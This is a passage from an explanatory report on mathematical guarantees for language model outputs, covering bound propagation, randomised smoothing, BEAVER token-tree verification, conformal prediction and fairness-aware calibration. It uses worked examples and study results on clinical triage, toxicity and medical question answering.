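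Researchers have also begun to compute guarantees for the judges themselves. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a judge's error rate using its errors on its training data and the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. A short description leaves little room for memorising individual examples, so performance on the training data is a better guide to new cases. Because the bound uses training data, the judge's developers do not have to set aside labelled data for testing. On a set of about 300,000 labelled answers, the error bounds for five small safety judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%.

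These are strong results for this kind of theory, but the bounds are too loose for most specialised tasks. If a judge is wrong up to 16.9% of the time and the measured failure rate is 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 22%. The calculation also requires the judge's weights, and the guarantee no longer holds if the audited model, its standing instructions or the mix of prompts changes.

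The checker in LLMCert-B agreed with people in 76% of cases. If it agreed equally often on the answers in LLMCert-B's certificates, the true share of unbiased results could be as low as 0.69 even when the interval for the checker's verdicts is 0.93 to 1.0.

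## What can be proved about a model's outputs

A mathematical proof covers inputs and answers that nobody has tested, and it does not rely on a sample being representative. Researchers have two main kinds of proof for language models. Bound propagation proves that a model's decision stays the same for every input in a region, such as a sentence and all the versions made by swapping in similar words. So far it has worked only on models much smaller than commercial ones. Token-tree verification bounds the probability that the answer to a single prompt has a given property. It has worked on open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the bounds are tight only when the answers are short. Both methods need the model's weights or token probabilities, which a user with only query access usually cannot get.

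### Passing ranges through a network

Bound propagation replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The network answers "yes" if y is positive. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 1. Now let each input vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. Then h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, so

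lowest possible y = 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6

highest possible y = 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4

Since y is always positive, the network answers "yes" for every input in the region, although nobody has tried them one by one.

The true range of y is 0.8 to 1.2. The calculated range is twice as wide because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both. In a larger region, where the inputs vary by up to 0.3, the calculation gives a lowest y of −0.2, while the true minimum is 0.4. The network still answers "yes" for every input in this region, but the calculation no longer proves it. Methods of this kind are sound but incomplete, meaning that everything they prove is true but they fail to prove some true statements.

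One improvement is to keep track of what the neurons have in common. Write x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1b, where a and b can be anything from −1 to 1. Then

h₁ = 1.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b

h₂ = 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.1b

y = 1 + 0.2b

The a cancels, and the range of y is exactly 0.8 to 1.2. A set written in this form is called a zonotope. The result is exact because neither sum can be negative. If a sum can be negative, the method has to enlarge the zonotope slightly to cover both cases. When the inputs vary by up to 0.3, a standard way of enlarging it gives a minimum y of 0.35, close to the true minimum of 0.4.

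Another improvement, called branch-and-bound, is to cut the region into parts and bound each part separately. In the example with 0.3, cutting the range of x₁ in half raises the simple lower bound from −0.2 to 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof. But the number of parts can double with every input the method cuts, and a sentence of 20 words with eight numbers per word has 160 inputs.

### Why depth and attention loosen the bounds

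Each layer works with the ranges from the layer before, so the errors compound. If every layer made the range twice as wide as necessary, as in the first calculation above, ten layers would make it about 1,000 times as wide as necessary.

Attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens, makes this worse. It multiplies and divides numbers that all depend on the same text. Suppose two tokens have attention scores s₁ and s₂, each between 0 and 1. The weight on the first token is

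exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

which really lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Bounding the top and bottom of the fraction separately gives a range of 0.18 to 1.36, although a weight can never exceed 1.

A simpler approach is to put an upper limit on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, then multiply these limits together. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these limits also become too pessimistic as layers are added. Training a model to keep them small forces it to spread its attention evenly, so it can no longer pick out the tokens that matter.

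### A fairness proof for a small model

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) used zonotopes to prove that changing gender words could not change a model's decision. They turned records from the 1994 US census into sentences listing details such as a person's sex, education and occupation. A small transformer (the type of network behind large language models) then predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

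A transformer first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Before training the rest of the network, Chen and colleagues trained the embeddings so that gender words such as "man" and "woman" lay very close together. Then, for each test sentence, they:

1. let every number in every word's embedding vary by up to ε;
2. passed the resulting zonotope through the network, and searched for the largest ε at which the prediction provably stayed the same;
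3. compared this ε with δ, the largest distance from "male" or "female" to any of its 50 nearest neighbours, which was 0.0003;
4. counted the sentence as certified if ε was at least δ.

One calculation covers all combinations of words in the region, even though a sentence of 20 words with five alternatives for each has more than 10¹⁵ versions. The team used the same method on a model that detects toxic comments, to prove that replacing one toxic word with a similar one could not stop the model from detecting a comment.

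| Task | Transformer blocks | Test accuracy | Sentences certified, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary prediction | 8 | 88% | 45 |
| Salary prediction | 10 | 88% | 6 |
| Toxicity detection | 3 | 95% | 25 |

Adding two blocks reduced the share of certified sentences from 90% to 12% with no change in accuracy. The method cannot show whether the larger model is less fair or just has looser bounds, so a missing certificate is not evidence of bias.

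These models are tiny. They represent each word with eight numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and choose between only two labels. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, the 110-million-parameter model mentioned earlier, because verifying it was intractable.

The proof also depends on building the model for the purpose. Without the special training of the embeddings, "male" and "female" were about 0.76 apart, roughly 2,500 times the distance in the main experiment, and no sentence passed. An employer could not expect useful results from applying the method to a model it already uses. Like other counterfactual tests, the certificate does not cover differences in occupation or working hours that correlate with gender.

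### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network. The user makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the original input can overturn it.

One version for text hides most of the words at random. Suppose a patient's message has n = 100 words, each copy shows only k = 10 of them, and somebody replaces d words of the message. A copy is affected only if it shows at least one of the replaced words, and the share of such copies is

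1 − C(n−d, k)/C(n, k)

Replacing two words could affect up to 19.1% of the copies. If 75% of all possible copies of the original message lead to "come in", at least 55.9% still will after any two replacements, so the majority answer cannot change. Three replacements could affect 27.3% of the copies and leave only 47.7%, so the guarantee covers at most two. In practice, the user estimates the 75% from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds at a confidence level, not with certainty.

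This method works with query access, but it is poorly suited to clinical use because each patient might require a thousand requests and most copies would hide the symptoms. Showing more words does not help. If each copy showed half of the message, replacing one word could affect half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would not be safe. The certificate also applies only to the vote, not to the model's ordinary answer, and it covers word-for-word replacements but not rewrites that move words around.

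In the conference talk outline *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models*, Li (2025) presents smoothing and branch-and-bound as key methods for certifying neural networks, but offers only preliminary results for large language models.

### Bounding every answer to one prompt

Asking a model the same question many times gives only an estimate of the probability of an acceptable answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on that probability. The results described here come from a later revision of the paper.

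The method builds a tree of possible answers. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. At every step the program takes the most probable piece of text that it has not yet dealt with. If this is the beginning of an answer, the program runs the model once, which is called a forward pass, to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is a complete answer, a checker accepts or rejects it. At any moment

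lower bound = total probability of the accepted answers

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected answers

Suppose a patient reports chest tightness, and the checker accepts only answers that tell the patient to come in today. For simplicity, each phrase below counts as one or two tokens.

| Text chosen | Probability | What the program does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
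| (empty answer) | 1.00 | Finds "Come" 0.58, "Please" 0.26, "Rest" 0.16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Come" | 0.58 | Finds "Come in today" 0.53, other 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Come in today" | 0.53 | Accepts it | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| "Please" | 0.26 | Finds "Please come in today" 0.17, "Please wait" 0.06, other 0.03 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| "Please come in today" | 0.17 | Accepts it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| "Rest" | 0.16 | Finds "Rest at home" 0.14, other 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
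| "Rest at home" | 0.14 | Rejects it | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| "Please wait" | 0.06 | Rejects it | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The program has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with 0.20. The remaining 0.10 could belong to either group, so the true probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.70 and 0.80. The model has therefore provably failed on this message if the clinic requires 90%, and provably passed if it requires 65%. If the clinic requires 75%, the program would have to explore more branches to determine whether the model passes.

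The user sets a tolerance, and the program stops when no unresolved piece of text is more probable than that. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always choosing the most probable piece reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes. To save time, their program drops very unlikely tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid.

LLMChecker, an earlier tool presented in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), also uses a tree. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens, for example enough to make up 90% of the probability, and groups the rest into a single "other" branch. Its results are exact for the part of the tree it keeps. But if each step keeps just 90%, only about 35% of the probability is left after ten steps. Finding that biased text has zero probability in that part would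 still leave the other 65% unchecked.

### Tests on five open-weight models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. The possible failures were leaking a real email address, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Every prompt included instructions designed to provoke a bad answer, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The researchers called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was provably below 90%, and safe if it was provably at least 90%.

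| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on the other. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxic text, but almost as many as Gemma-3-12B for insecure code.

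The researchers compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky. On email addresses, the two programs reached nearly the same verdicts, but random sampling took about 13 times as many passes because it kept producing the same few addresses.

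Ordinary sampling could also have detected the danger. The rival program had to reach certainty, whereas an ordinary test only counts good and bad answers. The rival's budget of 2,500 passes was enough for about 78 answers of the maximum length. If 25 of those were acceptable, which is close to the most that BEAVER's bounds allow for Gemma-3-12B on an average toxicity prompt, a Clopper–Pearson bound would put the true share of acceptable answers below 45% with 95% confidence, far under the required 90%. The proof removes the remaining 5% doubt.

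Sampling can give a more useful result than BEAVER's bounds when a model rarely fails. In tests for insecure code, BEAVER's upper and lower bounds for Qwen3-4B were about 25 percentage points apart on average, so for a typical prompt they could not show that the failure rate was below 1%. A sample of 300 answers with no failures can show this at 95% confidence.

The two approaches can also be combined. The 300 prompts were a random sample from a larger collection, so Wadhwa and colleagues could apply a Clopper–Pearson interval to the number proved risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts in the collection are risky for every one of the five models.

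### Bounds that can show only danger

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search a similar tree for harmful answers only. They average a model's activations over 64 harmful example answers and over 64 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction for harm, much as Karvonen and Marks found one for race. The program then explores beginnings of answers that are both likely and close to this direction. Each time it finds a harmful answer, it adds that answer's probability to a running total, L, so the true probability of harm is at least L. If the direction is a poor guide, the program misses more harmful answers and L is smaller, but L is still a valid lower bound.

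The method can therefore prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. If the search finds nothing, L is zero, either because the model is harmless or because the search missed its harmful outputs.

Nazeri and colleagues tested small models on requests for dangerous or illegal information, with a limit of only 1,000 generated tokens. For one such request to Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for their probability. The search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004%, or about one answer in 2.4 million. This shows that a harmful answer is possible but gives little indication of how often users would see one, since the true rate could be a hundred thousand times higher. In most of the tests, the checker counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, whatever the context.

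Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this search and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the same budget as BEAVER. For Gemma-3-12B on toxic text, it proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47. The gap was smaller in the other three comparisons, and as expected the search never proved a prompt safe. The comparison put the search at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it tested whether bad answers made up more than 10% of the total, and Nazeri and colleagues had designed their search for much rarer events.

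### What stops users

The first obstacle is access to the model. BEAVER requires the probability of every next token, and the zonotope method and the search by Nazeri and colleagues also require the network's internal values. A provider could run these methods on its own model and publish the results, but its customers would have to trust that the results were correct.

No method can fully make up for missing access. Agarwal and colleagues note that a program which can only send queries must, in the worst case, try every possible input before it can prove anything about all of them. A model might behave perfectly on every text but one, and its other answers would not reveal the exception. Trying every input is feasible, however, when a task has few of them. If an employer's form has 50 occupations, ten levels of education and two sexes, there are only 1,000 combinations, and trying them all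 amounts to a proof, provided that the server always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Long answers are the second obstacle. The limit on reply length was 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks. If every token in a 200-token reply had a probability of 80%, the whole reply would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The program would have to examine an enormous number of such replies before the bounds moved noticeably away from 0 and 1. Lowering the tolerance leaves fewer prompts undecided but requires much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut undecided prompts from 176 to 99, but raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to 6,100.

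Reasoning models write far more text than that before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues dealt with this by sampling 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts and bounding only the answer that followed each text. With one of the two models, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some reasoning texts and safe after others. A proof that depends on one reasoning text is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer the next time a user asks the same question.

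The proofs also assume exact probabilities and fixed settings. BEAVER's results hold at a temperature of 1 and for the tested weights. The rounding differences described earlier also affect them. Wadhwa and colleagues mention variation in the served probabilities as one reason a repeat run placed up to two prompts per category differently.

### Turning "fair" and "equivalent" into rules

A proof needs a specification that a computer can check, and the properties users care about rarely come in that form. BEAVER's checker for leaked addresses looked for 3,294 known addresses. Its checker for insecure code applied 64 rules about suspicious patterns, and its checker for toxic text was another model with a cut-off score. The exact cut-off mattered little in an earlier run on 318 prompts, where raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the number of risky prompts for Gemma-3-12B from 251 to 242. Even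 so, a proof based on this checker applies only to what the classifier labels toxic, which is not the same as what a reader would find offensive.

Chen and colleagues had to define which words were interchangeable. They started from published word lists and then used distance between embeddings. They acknowledge that experts would have to select and update such lists. Their examples of toxic terms include "gay", which is often a neutral description. A moderation model proved to treat "gay" like an insult would be consistent, but it would misjudge neutral uses of the word.

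A rule for "clinically equivalent" wording in medical messages is even harder to write. Changing "no chest pain" to "severe chest pain" replaces a single word, so the smoothing certificate described above would guarantee the same answer even though the answer should change. Doctors can judge individual messages, as they did in the triage study, but a proof needs a rule, set in advance, that correctly classifies every pair of messages, including pairs no doctor has seen.

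Some kinds of fairness are easier to specify than others. A lender could require that two applications differing only in the applicant's sex have almost the same probability of approval. If a token tree gave bounds on the probability of approval of 0.70 to 0.80 for the man and 0.55 to 0.65 for the woman, the gap must be between 5 and 25 percentage points. No analysis of the network alone can prove equal opportunity, because that also depends on facts outside the network, such as which patients actually needed a visit.

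### Prospects for larger models

Token-tree verification seems likely to be useful for narrow tasks. The number of forward passes it needs depends on how many different answers a model is likely to give, not on the number of parameters. On toxic text, Llama-3.3-70B needed an average of 511 passes per prompt and Qwen3-4B needed 560. Each prompt took about two minutes for code or toxic text. With 32 prompts running at once, a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one or two GPUs.

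Many specialised tasks also have very short answers. If an open-weight model must answer the triage question with a single "yes" or "no" and no reasoning, the tree has one level, and one forward pass gives the probability almost exactly. A clinic or employer that can accept this format, and whatever accuracy the model loses by not reasoning, can already get this kind of proof. For long answers, however, the theorem about the fewest possible passes shows that a better search order cannot greatly reduce the number needed.

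Bound propagation is still limited, but it is improving. Chen and colleagues report that a 2020 method could handle changes to at most two words in a sentence, and that by 2021 zonotopes allowed changes to every word. Recent work addresses specific weaknesses. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) concerns tighter bounds for the softmax step in attention, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) concerns more precise bounds for transformers as a whole. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques for splitting very large models across many processors to verification.

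More processors would make it feasible to analyse larger networks, but they would not by themselves tighten the ranges that the analysis produces. Agarwal and colleagues instead approximate the model with a simpler machine, called a weighted automaton, that existing algorithms can check. Their construction covers a one-layer transformer, whereas Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. For the models that most users rely on, a proof covering every harmless rewording of a long message is probably still far off. Even with a much faster verifier, somebody would have to write down which rewordings are harmless.

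## Error rates guaranteed by offering several answers or withholding one

Conformal prediction lets a user choose an error rate in advance. The software then offers more answers, or deletes more of an answer, until errors stay below that rate on average. The method works with any model, and in experiments it usually achieves the chosen rate on cases like those used to set it up.

These guarantees make the answers less useful. To include the correct answer 90% of the time on medical multiple-choice questions, two small models had to return between 63% and 89% of the options. With GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, and a 95% target, the method deleted the entire answer on 49% to 83% of questions, depending on the test.

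### From past cases to a threshold

Suppose the clinic's model sorts each message into one of four categories: ambulance, visit today, visit this week, or stay at home. The clinic takes 99 past messages for which physicians have settled the right category. These are the calibration cases. For each one it looks up the probability that the model gave to the right category and computes a score:

sᵢ = 1 − p(right category for message i)

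A high score means that the model thought the right category unlikely. The clinic sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. For a target error rate α, the threshold q is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. For a new message x, the software returns every category y that passes the threshold:

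C(x) = { y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q }

If q is 0.85, the answers offered are all the categories with a probability of at least 15%. A message with probabilities of 55% for "today", 30% for "this week", 10% for "home" and 5% for "ambulance" gets two answers, "today" and "this week". A message with 92% for "today" gets only that answer.

The set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the new message and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old scores. In 90 of those places it is no higher than q, so the right category is in the set 90% of the time. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives this proof for language models. It also shows that, if no two scores are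 equal, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Poor probabilities only make the sets larger. But the 90% is an average over all the samples of 99 messages that the clinic might have drawn. For any one sample, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A very small sample gives no useful threshold. With a 10% error target and eight calibration cases, k would be nine, and the software would have to return every category for every message.

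### Results on medical questions

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic examination questions. The models' own probabilities were badly wrong. Qwen2.5-7B assigned its answer a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were correct. Even so, coverage came within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability.

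The table shows the results for a 90% target, after a correction for overconfidence. Most questions had four options.

| Model and questions | Accuracy with one answer | Average share of options returned | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

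The sets from Jais on Arabic questions contained almost no information, because picking 90% of the options at random would also give 90% coverage. The English and Arabic questions come from different examinations, and Mariya does not attribute the difference to language.

The 90% guarantee also does not apply separately to sets of each size. A set that includes every option always contains the right answer but gives the user no information. Excluding those, Jais's sets for Arabic questions contained the right answer only about 70% of the time, even though the guarantee held overall. A doctor who used these smaller sets to rule out options would have ruled out the right answer about three times in ten.

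Stronger models need much smaller sets of answers. The best models tested by Nananukul and Kejriwal got more than 90% of MedQA questions right with a single answer, so one answer per question would be enough to meet a 90% target on those questions. For such models, the method is useful mainly for harder tasks and stricter targets.

The usual score needs token probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which tests medical models at a 90% target, gets these probabilities for GPT models from OpenAI's interface. If a provider does not return them, the user can run the model repeatedly and use the share of runs that gave each answer instead, and the theorem still holds.

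### Removing claims from a written answer

A free-text answer has too many possible versions to list. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied conformal prediction to single tokens. Its sets contained the correct token 91.2% of the time but averaged 847 tokens. *TECP* (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and had to keep about nine of them to meet a 10% error target.

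Mohri and Hashimoto proposed deleting the doubtful parts of one answer instead. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer comparing the drugs amitriptyline and alprazolam that contains 21 claims. Two are false, including the statement that confusion is not a typical side effect.

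Each claim then gets a score for how likely it is to be true. One option is to have the model answer the question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim. People check the claims in the calibration answers, and for each answer i the software records

Vᵢ = the highest score of any false claim in answer i

The threshold is again the k-th smallest of these values. Suppose there are 99 answers, the target is 10%, and the 90th smallest value is 3. The software then keeps only claims that appear in at least four of the five extra answers. It can keep a false claim only if the new answer's V is above 3, which happens at most 10% of the time.

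Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions of each type. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter kept roughly half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims.

The filter costs much more at stricter targets. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied it to GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, which searched Wikipedia before answering. These are the results at a 95% target:

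| Model | Question set | Questions with any answer left | Remaining answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 95% |

An empty answer contains no false claim, so the method counts it as correct. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, about 98% of outputs were "fully supported", but 83% of all outputs were empty. Among the non-empty answers, 11% contained an unsupported claim, about twice the promised 5%. The filter still helped, since the figure was 35% without it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-4o-mini.

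The small sample probably explains some of the loss. Rehman and Yeh used 30 calibration questions at a time, and at a 95% target the formula selects the largest of the 30 values. One false claim with a very high score was therefore enough to raise the threshold for all the other claims. The models also judged whether their own claims were supported, so the percentages depend on judgements that may repeat the errors in the claims.

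Noh and colleagues try to lose fewer true claims by assessing claims together. Their software sorts the claims from most to least probable and keeps adding them while the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims. Several language models supply the probabilities. In their experiments, this kept substantially more true claims than earlier methods at the same target. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) instead lets the promised level vary between medical questions. A promise of 95% for one patient and 60% for the next would make it hard for a clinic to plan. Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes users need a fixed level.

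Deleting claims can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as true. No version of the filter can add a fact that the model left out, so if an answer omits a dangerous interaction between two drugs, the filtered answer will omit it too.

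### When new cases differ from old ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the calibration cases are not exchangeable with the new ones. They set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller open-weight models. The share of answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. A clinic's threshold may therefore miss its target when the provider replaces the model, even if the patients stay the same.

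A second test replaced some of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Putting the same proportion of false claims into the calibration data restored the promised rate, but many more answers were empty because the scores could not separate true claims from plausible false ones. A user would also have to know the proportion of false claims in advance.

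### Declining to answer

A simpler system gives one answer when the model is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. Mariya ranked questions by the gap between the model's two most likely options. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions with the largest gaps, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. A person would have had to handle the other 80%.

The 9.8% is a measured error rate and is not guaranteed. To guarantee an error rate among the answered cases, the clinic has to choose a cut-off and compute a confidence bound on the error rate above it, as for any other failure rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method of this kind for neural networks in 2017.

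The claim filter's guarantee is weaker because it limits how often the system shows a false claim across all questions, including those with empty answers. If the guarantee is 90% and the filter removes every claim from 80% of answers, the guarantee holds even when half of the remaining answers contain a false claim. A clinic comparing two systems should therefore ask each provider for the error rate among the answers shown and the share of questions that get an answer.

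### A promise that holds on average but not for each group

Coverage of 90% can conceal large differences between patients. If coverage is 95% for 80% of patients and 70% for the other 20%, the average is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The smaller group's error rate is 30%, six times that of the larger group, and the system keeps its promise exactly.

The standard remedy is group-wise calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The clinic sorts its calibration cases by group and computes a separate threshold for each, so the theorem holds within every group. Noh and colleagues use this for claim removal, but they group by categories such as type of medical question, not by kind of patient.

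Each group needs its own data. A group's true coverage typically lies within about three percentage points of the target with 99 cases, and within about six or seven with 19. Three age bands, two sexes and three income levels make 18 groups, so 99 cases for each would require 1,782 messages with a known right answer and known demographics. Guaranteeing coverage for every individual patient is mathematically impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

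Some newer methods avoid splitting the data completely. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) seeks guarantees that hold simultaneously for overlapping groups, such as women and patients over seventy. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on features of the question and reports more reliable results for subgroups.

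### Equal coverage and unequal decisions

If a doctor makes the final choice, coverage matters only for its effect on that choice. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran randomised trials with 600 people to see who benefits from answer sets. Participants named the occupation of a person in a photograph, named the occupation described in a biography, or identified the emotion in a voice recording. Some worked without help, while others saw answer sets with a 90% coverage target, calibrated either with one threshold for everyone or separately by group. The groups were age bands for the photographs, and women and men for the other two tasks.

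The last column below measures how unequally the groups benefited. It is the improvement in the odds of a correct decision for the group that gained most, divided by the improvement for the group that gained least, so 1.00 means equal benefit.

| Task and calibration | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in average set size | Unequal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
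| Photographs, group-wise | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, one threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, group-wise | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, one threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices, group-wise | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Group-wise calibration made coverage more equal but decisions less equal in all three tasks. The model is less accurate for some groups, so the software has to give longer lists for those groups to reach 90% coverage, and longer lists are less helpful to the person deciding. With group-wise sets, the odds of a correct decision rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. The fall was not statistically significant, so the agreement between the three tasks is better evidence than any single figure.

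*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with language models making the final decision and added a fourth task, predicting income. Unequal set sizes were again associated with unequal benefit, and more equal coverage with less equal benefit. But the models poorly reproduced the size of the effect in people. On biographies, the best-served group's advantage over the worst-served rose from 12% to 33% with human participants, and only from 6.9% to 8.1% with a language model.

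Both studies recommend aiming for sets of equal size. Liu and colleagues favour separate thresholds for clusters of similarly difficult answers, not for groups of people. Equal sizes seem right when a skilled person chooses from the set and can consider answers outside it. They are riskier when software discards everything outside the set, because the group with harder cases then has more missed diagnoses. As with the fairness criteria in lending, the clinic usually cannot equalise both set size and the rate of missed diagnoses, so it should decide how staff will use the sets before choosing between them. None of the participants were doctors, so a trial with clinicians and real triage categories would be a better guide.

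### COFT: conformal sets for words that do not depend on demographics

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, use conformal calibration to make a model's wording less sensitive to race, sex or religion. COFT stands for Chain of Fair Thought, and it intervenes at every token, including those in the model's written reasoning:

1. It copies the prompt and replaces the sensitive words with neutral placeholders of the same length in tokens.
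2. It runs the model on both prompts and blends the two sets of scores: z = (1 − λ) × z(original) + λ × z(masked). The examples in the paper use λ = 0.6.
3. It keeps only tokens whose probability is at least τ in both the blended and the masked version, and samples the next token from those.

The threshold τ comes from conformal calibration on texts whose true next token is known. In one example, the model is asked who probably received a ticket after police stopped a Latino driver for a broken taillight. It gives "the Latino driver" a probability of 38% with the original prompt and 5% with the masked one. With τ at 6%, COFT excludes that wording and most often writes "the driver".

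The theorem guarantees that the filter keeps the true next token with probability at least 1 − α. It does not guarantee that two patients who differ only in race will get the same advice. The blending and the double threshold reduce bias, but the evidence for this is experimental.

That evidence is fairly good for the six models tested, though all are small or old by the standards of late 2026. With Llama-2-13B, the rate of biased answers on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, fell from 27% to 14%, and the gap between groups in a set of hiring decisions fell from 18.4 to 11.8 percentage points. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, slipping from 47.9% to 47.5%. Blending alone lowered an average of six bias measures to 0.149, and adding the conformal filter lowered it further to 0.129.

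Fayyazi and colleagues state several limits:

- The guarantee covers one token at a time. Their simple bound for a text of T tokens is 1 − Tα, which reaches zero after ten tokens if α is 10%. A useful promise for a whole answer needs separate calibration on complete texts.
- It assumes exchangeable prompts. At a 90% target, coverage was 91% on familiar prompts, 88% after a change of style and 87% after a change of topic.
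- It needs the model's scores for every token.
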